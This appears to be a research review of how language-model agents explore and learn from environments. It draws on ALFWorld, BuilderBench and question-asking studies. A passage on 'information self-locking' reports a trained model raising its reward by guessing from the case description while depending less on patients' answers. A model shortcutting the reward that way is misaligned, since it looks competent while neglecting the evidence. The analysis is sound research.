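*AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, 2026) analyses four failures by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had three episodes per task and wrote itself a summary of what it had learned. The simplest target is a T, with one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube is directly above an edge of the lower one, and the slightest push tips it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its diagonal is about 5.7 cm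 and its corners then extend about 0.8 cm beyond the centres of the upper cubes.

Claude saw a cube slide off and noted that the overlap was marginal. It guessed that the two upper cubes would steady each other and planned to retry with small changes to height, order and grip, but it never found the rotation.

The researchers attribute such failures to a lack of exploration, both in the physical world and in "the space of thoughts", meaning the search for new plans. The T is mainly a planning problem, because the agent knew the size of the cubes and the target positions and could have worked out the solution without touching a block. As with the Sokoban puzzles discussed earlier, a low score here can reflect difficult planning more than poor experiments.

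A second failure is better evidence that Claude neglected to experiment. While trying to pack four cubes tightly together, it concluded that one of the gripper's two orientations was inaccurate. It could have tested that orientation by placing a single cube on an empty part of the floor, but it planned to avoid it instead. The actual problem was that the cubes overlapped unless each was turned by 45 degrees.

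In a third task, the goal was to have two cubes in mid-air, which the robot can achieve by holding both at once. Claude guessed that there was an invisible support and planned a test of this idea, with a different next step for each result. But it overlooked evidence from its first episode, which had already ruled the idea out because the cubes had ended up on the ground.

These cases come from single runs with little room for trial and error. In one appendix example, an episode lasts 18 simulated seconds. Claude put the time per placement at about 2.8 seconds in its notes, so an agent could make about six placements per episode. An agent that expects to need most of them for the structure has a reason not to experiment.

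As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent can succeed at these tasks without a complete model. A household agent that finds the tomato on the first table it checks can finish without entering most of the house. An agent that has built the T may still be unable to predict which other arrangements would fall.

### Choosing where to look by information gain

Much of the work on improving exploration uses ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. The agent gets an instruction such as "put a clean knife on the countertop". It can go straight to any piece of furniture in the room, but it can't see what is inside until it gets there and, sometimes, opens a door or drawer.

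Fine-tuned agents often search these rooms by habit. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, put such an agent in rooms that resembled its training rooms but had objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, it repeated a search pattern from training. Their alternative, which needs no training, has the model keep an explicit belief and choose each look by its expected information gain:

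1. The model writes a few general hypotheses about the household, such as "cabinets usually contain cups".
2. It turns these into a probability for each kind of place where the object might be.
3. For several likely places, it imagines what the agent might see there and how each observation would change the probabilities.
4. The agent goes to the place with the largest expected fall in entropy.
5. The model revises its hypotheses and probabilities after the real observation.

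The method completed 76.0% of ALFWorld tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 22.1% for ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The best competing method was ReflAct, which has the model reflect on its situation and goal before each action. ReflAct scored 60.5% with Llama, but with GPT-4 it scored 93.3%, compared with 90.0% for the new method.

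Bae and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method:

| Version | Success, percent | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 74.6 | 19.8 |
| Fixed initial belief | 82.8 | 14.5 |
| Updated belief, likeliest place first | 82.4 | 11.7 |
| Updated belief and tree search | 85.0 | 14.7 |
| Updated belief, tree search and information gain | 87.4 | 13.8 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, came from the model's initial guesses about where things are. Updating the belief didn't raise the success rate by itself, but it saved almost three steps per task. Information gain added 2.4 points, or about three tasks in a test set of the usual 134 or 140.

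Information gain adds little in this kind of search because, when looking in a place reveals only whether the cup is there, the most likely place also yields the most expected information, whatever the probabilities. For example, if an agent gives the cabinet a probability of 0.5, the drawer 0.3 and the shelf 0.2, the expected gains are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.72 bits. Information gain can favour a different place only when looking also reveals something about other places, such as when a cabinet full of plates suggests that the next one contains cups.

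This also makes another test harder to interpret. When forced to choose places with a lower expected information gain, the agent succeeded less often, but those places were probably also less likely to contain the object. A further test varied how much weight the agent gave to information gain relative to how predictable the observation was. Success was highest, at 84.3%, when information gain had no weight, and between 79.8% and 81.3% otherwise. Most of the method's benefit therefore seems to come from a sensible belief and an organised search.

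The method relies on the object staying in place until the agent finds it. It also needs a model that can imagine plausible observations, and Bae and colleagues found that some smaller models couldn't do this reliably.

### Training agents to explore before they have a task

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates exploring from doing the task. An agent first explores the environment without a goal for up to a fixed number of steps and writes a summary of what it learned. It then receives the task and uses the summary to carry it out.

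Exploration Checkpoint Coverage measures how much of an environment an agent explores. For each environment, a program uses the simulator's internal data to list checkpoints, including locations, objects and actions that work on particular objects. Coverage is the share of these that the agent reaches or verifies. If a home has 30 checkpoints and the agent visits eight locations, handles nine objects and performs four of the listed actions, its coverage is 21/30, or 70%. The measure doesn't require a language model as judge, but it counts only what the agent encountered, so an agent can get full coverage and still write a summary with mistakes.

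In one study, several models explored three text environments: ALFWorld, a science simulation called ScienceWorld, and a crafting game called TextCraft. The study then gave each explorer's summary to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate changed.

| Explorer | Coverage, percent | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |
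| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6 | −1.2 |

Poor exploration was slightly worse than no exploration, probably because the summaries added text without much useful information. Training on tasks also made both Qwen models explore less.

This design comes close to the yoked comparison that is missing from the studies of the active-passive gap, since one model explores and another does the task. But the explorer passes on a summary instead of its raw observations, so Claude's advantage could come from choosing better observations, describing them better, or both. Knowledge of the environment was also not what Qwen3-4B lacked most, since Claude's summaries raised its average success only from 23.4% to about 32%, while training it on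 the tasks raised it to 73.9%.

Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models with reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each situation, and training made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In five out of six attempts, the reward was for completing a task. In the others, the model had no task and its reward was its coverage. The table shows average success rates over the three environments, in percent.

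| Model and training | Task only | Explore first, then task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks | 68.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Exploration training and an exploration phase together added 4.7 and 5.6 points to the best result from task training. Agents that skipped the exploration phase and went straight to the task still got more than half of that gain, so the training taught the models something useful besides how to survey a new home. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the agents recovered from 20.1% of their errors, compared with none before.

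Two ALFWorld cases suggest what the models learned. In a bedroom, the task-trained model looked around once and declared that it was done, with zero coverage. The model with exploration training took 49 steps and reached 87%. When it tried to examine a book on the bed, it got the reply "Nothing happens", but it could examine the book after picking it up. It then tried to take a laptop as well and found that it could carry only one object.

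Both models had to cool a mug in a kitchen and put it on the coffee machine. The model with exploration training needed seven steps, while the other used all 100 and spent the last five trying to cool the mug with the fridge when it wasn't at the fridge. Many facts in the successful model's notes, such as the limit of carrying one object at a time, apply in every ALFWorld home. A model that learns these facts in training can use them later without exploring, which would explain the gains on tasks without an exploration phase.

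To test whether the skill transfers, the researchers moved objects in ALFWorld, changed the conditions for using them, or added similar objects as distractions. These changes hurt models with exploration training less than models trained only on tasks, and the models that explored first did best. The results show transfer to altered versions of a familiar game, but they are weaker evidence of transfer to a new kind of environment, where the possible actions and the form of the observations would also differ.

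The researchers tried six mixes of task and exploration attempts with Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, and five task attempts to one exploration attempt worked best. They report the same ALFWorld scores in their main results, so those scores may be slightly too high. Coverage rewards also require a simulator where a program can list everything there is to find, which is rarely possible for a website or a real house.

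### How rewards for the final answer can discourage good questions

Training on tasks reduced exploration in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Zou and colleagues offer an explanation for a similar problem in agents that learn by asking questions. They call it information self-locking, and it works as follows in the patient interview:

1. The model asks poor questions, so the patient's answers contain little evidence.
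2. When it does ask a good question, it often fails to adjust its diagnosis to the answer.
3. Training rewards only the final diagnosis. A good question earns nothing extra if the model ignored the answer, so training doesn't make good questions more common.
4. Because the answers contain little evidence, the model also gets little practice in using them. It can improve its score more easily by guessing from the initial description of the case.

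During training of Qwen2.5-7B, the reward rose, but the model's questions didn't become more informative and it used the answers only slightly better. When the questions stayed the same but a stronger method updated the beliefs, informative questions were much more closely related to success. This supports the second and third steps, since the model's own reasoning had hidden the value of its questions.

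The clearest sign of the shortcut comes from a test in which the patient answered every question with "Unknown". This lowered the model's diagnostic accuracy from 41.25% to 30.50% before training, and from 61.00% to 55.50% after training. The trained model was more accurate but depended only about half as much on the patient's answers.

Zou and colleagues also prove a bound on how fast such a model can improve. Let I be how much its questions would raise the probability of the right answer if it updated its belief perfectly, and C how far its belief actually moves toward the truth. For a small training step of size η, under the paper's assumptions and leaving out smaller terms:

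- The gain in I is at most η × α × C.
- The gain in C is at most η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C).

The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the task. If they all equal 1, η is 0.1, and I and C are both 0.01, one step can raise I by at most 0.001 and C by at most 0.002. Each ability improves slowly because both are weak. The model can eventually escape, but it may take many steps.

Their remedy gives separate feedback on each step of the conversation. A question gets a plus if the patient's reply contains new evidence and a minus if it doesn't. If three questions get a plus and two get a minus, training adds λ/3 of credit to each of the three and subtracts λ/2 from each of the two, where λ sets the strength of the correction. These changes add up to zero, so the method moves credit within the conversation without changing its overall reward. A belief update gets a plus if the model's confidence in the correct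 answer rises, so this part needs training data with known answers.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, for three kinds of task. In the preference task, the agent asks a simulated user to compare items on three attributes and estimates how much the user cares about each attribute. In the troubleshooting task, it asks questions to find out what is wrong with a device or service.

| Model and task | Untrained | Final reward only | Feedback on questions | Feedback on questions and beliefs |
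|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, preferences | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, diagnosis | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard troubleshooting | 13.33 | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preferences | 12.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, diagnosis | 35.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard troubleshooting | 17.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

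Giving feedback only on questions improved every result in the table. For Llama, this produced most of the gain, but for Qwen in the preference task, most of the gain came from adding feedback on beliefs. In the runs that Zou and colleagues examined closely, feedback on questions also helped the model use the answers better, as their account of the problem predicts.

The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. A robustness test reversed some of the feedback at random. On the preference task, Qwen scored 80.3 with no reversals, 40.0 with 10% reversed and 65.0 with 20% reversed. Feedback that is reversed half the time contains no information and should not have helped, yet Qwen scored 30.3 with it, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. Differences of ten points or more can therefore arise by chance on that task.

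The method also worked on a customer-service benchmark in which an agent and a simulated user repair a phone connection together. With ordinary training, Qwen2.5-14B increasingly told the user to make the repairs and used its own tools less. The new method raised its average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over 70 training steps. Training and testing used the same kinds of task, so the results don't show that a model trained to question patients would ask better questions elsewhere.

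### Exploring where predictions fail

An agent can also look for experiences that its current world model can't explain. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) does this with three parts. One language model predicts the result of an action, with a set of written hypotheses in its prompt. A second proposes better hypotheses, and the system tends to keep those that make the observed results more probable. An explorer receives a reward of −log P for each result, where P is the probability the first model gave it. A result given a probability of 0.9 brings a reward of about 0.1, and one given 0.01 brings about 4.6, so the explorer learns to seek results to which the first model gives a low probability.

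The test environment is a text game in which watering a seed grows a plant. Feeding one plant to a young small herbivore makes it grow, while a big herbivore needs two. The researchers used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and checked how often the correct result was among its three most likely predictions.

| Explorer | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
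| No exploration or hypotheses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random actions | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Reward for surprise | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Scripted, from easy to hard | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The last three rows use the same prediction method, so the differences between them come from the observations the explorer collected. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that choosing observations better improves a world model. The script did best because it covered the simple rules first, so the second model could form hypotheses about them before it saw the harder cases.

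But the explorer was a small neural network, not a language model. It took 1.44 million actions (400 rounds of 3,600), far more than would be practical in a game that counts an agent's actions. The reward for surprise also happened to suit this game, because important events have longer descriptions that are harder to predict. In an environment with random events, such an explorer can get stuck watching something that will always be surprising, like television static.

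The hypotheses didn't transfer when Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the observations but kept the rules. Accuracy on all three kinds of growth fell to zero for every explorer. Many of the hypotheses had quoted examples from the original game instead of stating general rules. A version of the model fine-tuned on the same observations had a perfect score in the original game and did somewhat better with the new wording, with accuracies of 0.07, 0.21 and 0.67.

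### When the agent overlooks what it has seen

Better exploration won't help an agent that ignores what it finds. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) looked for ALFWorld runs in which an agent saw something important and then reasoned as if it hadn't, for example by continuing to search for a knife after seeing one on the table. This happened in 70% to 77% of failed runs by two kinds of trained agent, but in only 7% of their successful runs.

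To find the cause, the researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions about the relevant fact at different moments and measured how strongly each model leaned toward "yes". Before choosing an action, the models did not clearly favor either answer. After choosing one but before seeing the result, they strongly favored the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved them only slightly toward the correct one. This is a form of belief inertia in which the outdated belief is only one step old.

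When the researchers added a correct description of the environment's state to the history, the agents succeeded more often. This suggests that the agents could have acted well with the right belief, although such a description may also include facts they hadn't yet observed.

Their remedy has the agent write down what it expected, compare this with what it observed, and update a written summary of its beliefs. This changes how the agent uses each observation but gives no advice on where to look. When the researchers built this routine into Qwen2.5-3B's reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 70.8% to 79.1% in unfamiliar ALFWorld homes and from 52.8% to 70.8% in new ScienceWorld tasks. The summary also replaces the full history, so part of the gain may come from giving a small model less to read.

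These gains are at least as large as those from Ye and colleagues' exploration training, though the models and training setups differ. For small models, using observations well seems to matter as much as choosing what to observe. The two also affect each other, because an agent that overlooks the knife will choose its next search badly.

### Whether strong models need the help

The routine of predicting, comparing and updating helped a larger model much less. When Wang, Leong and colleagues added it to DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct prompting, the success rate rose by only 0.7 to 3.1 points across their three benchmarks. The model still failed about half of the ALFWorld tasks, so it had room to improve. Similarly, in Bae and colleagues' tests, the belief-based search beat the best competing method with Llama 70B but not with GPT-4.

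A small model trained to ask better questions can outperform a stronger model without that training on some tasks but not others. OpenAI's o4-mini, without extra training, scored 74.67% on Zou and colleagues' diagnosis task, well above the best trained Qwen2.5-7B. On the hard troubleshooting task, it scored 26.33%, below the trained Qwen model's 42.33%. Medical knowledge probably helped o4-mini with diagnosis, whereas success at troubleshooting depended more on finding out about the particular fault.

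None of these studies tested its remedy on models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results for Claude suggest that strong models may be limited more by their inclination to explore than by their ability. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints in Ye and colleagues' environments without any exploration training, using a prompt that told it to explore systematically, try each action instead of assuming what it does, and trust observations over expectations. In BuilderBench, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying to build the structure it was given, much as models in the query games settled early on a promising option.

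Block-building also requires harder planning and finer control than opening drawers. One could separate these explanations by giving Claude a BuilderBench episode with no target and telling it to find out how the blocks behave. If it then discovered that a rotated cube can support two others, its earlier failure would have come from not trying things out. If it learned how the blocks behave but still couldn't build the leaning tower, planning would be the more likely cause.
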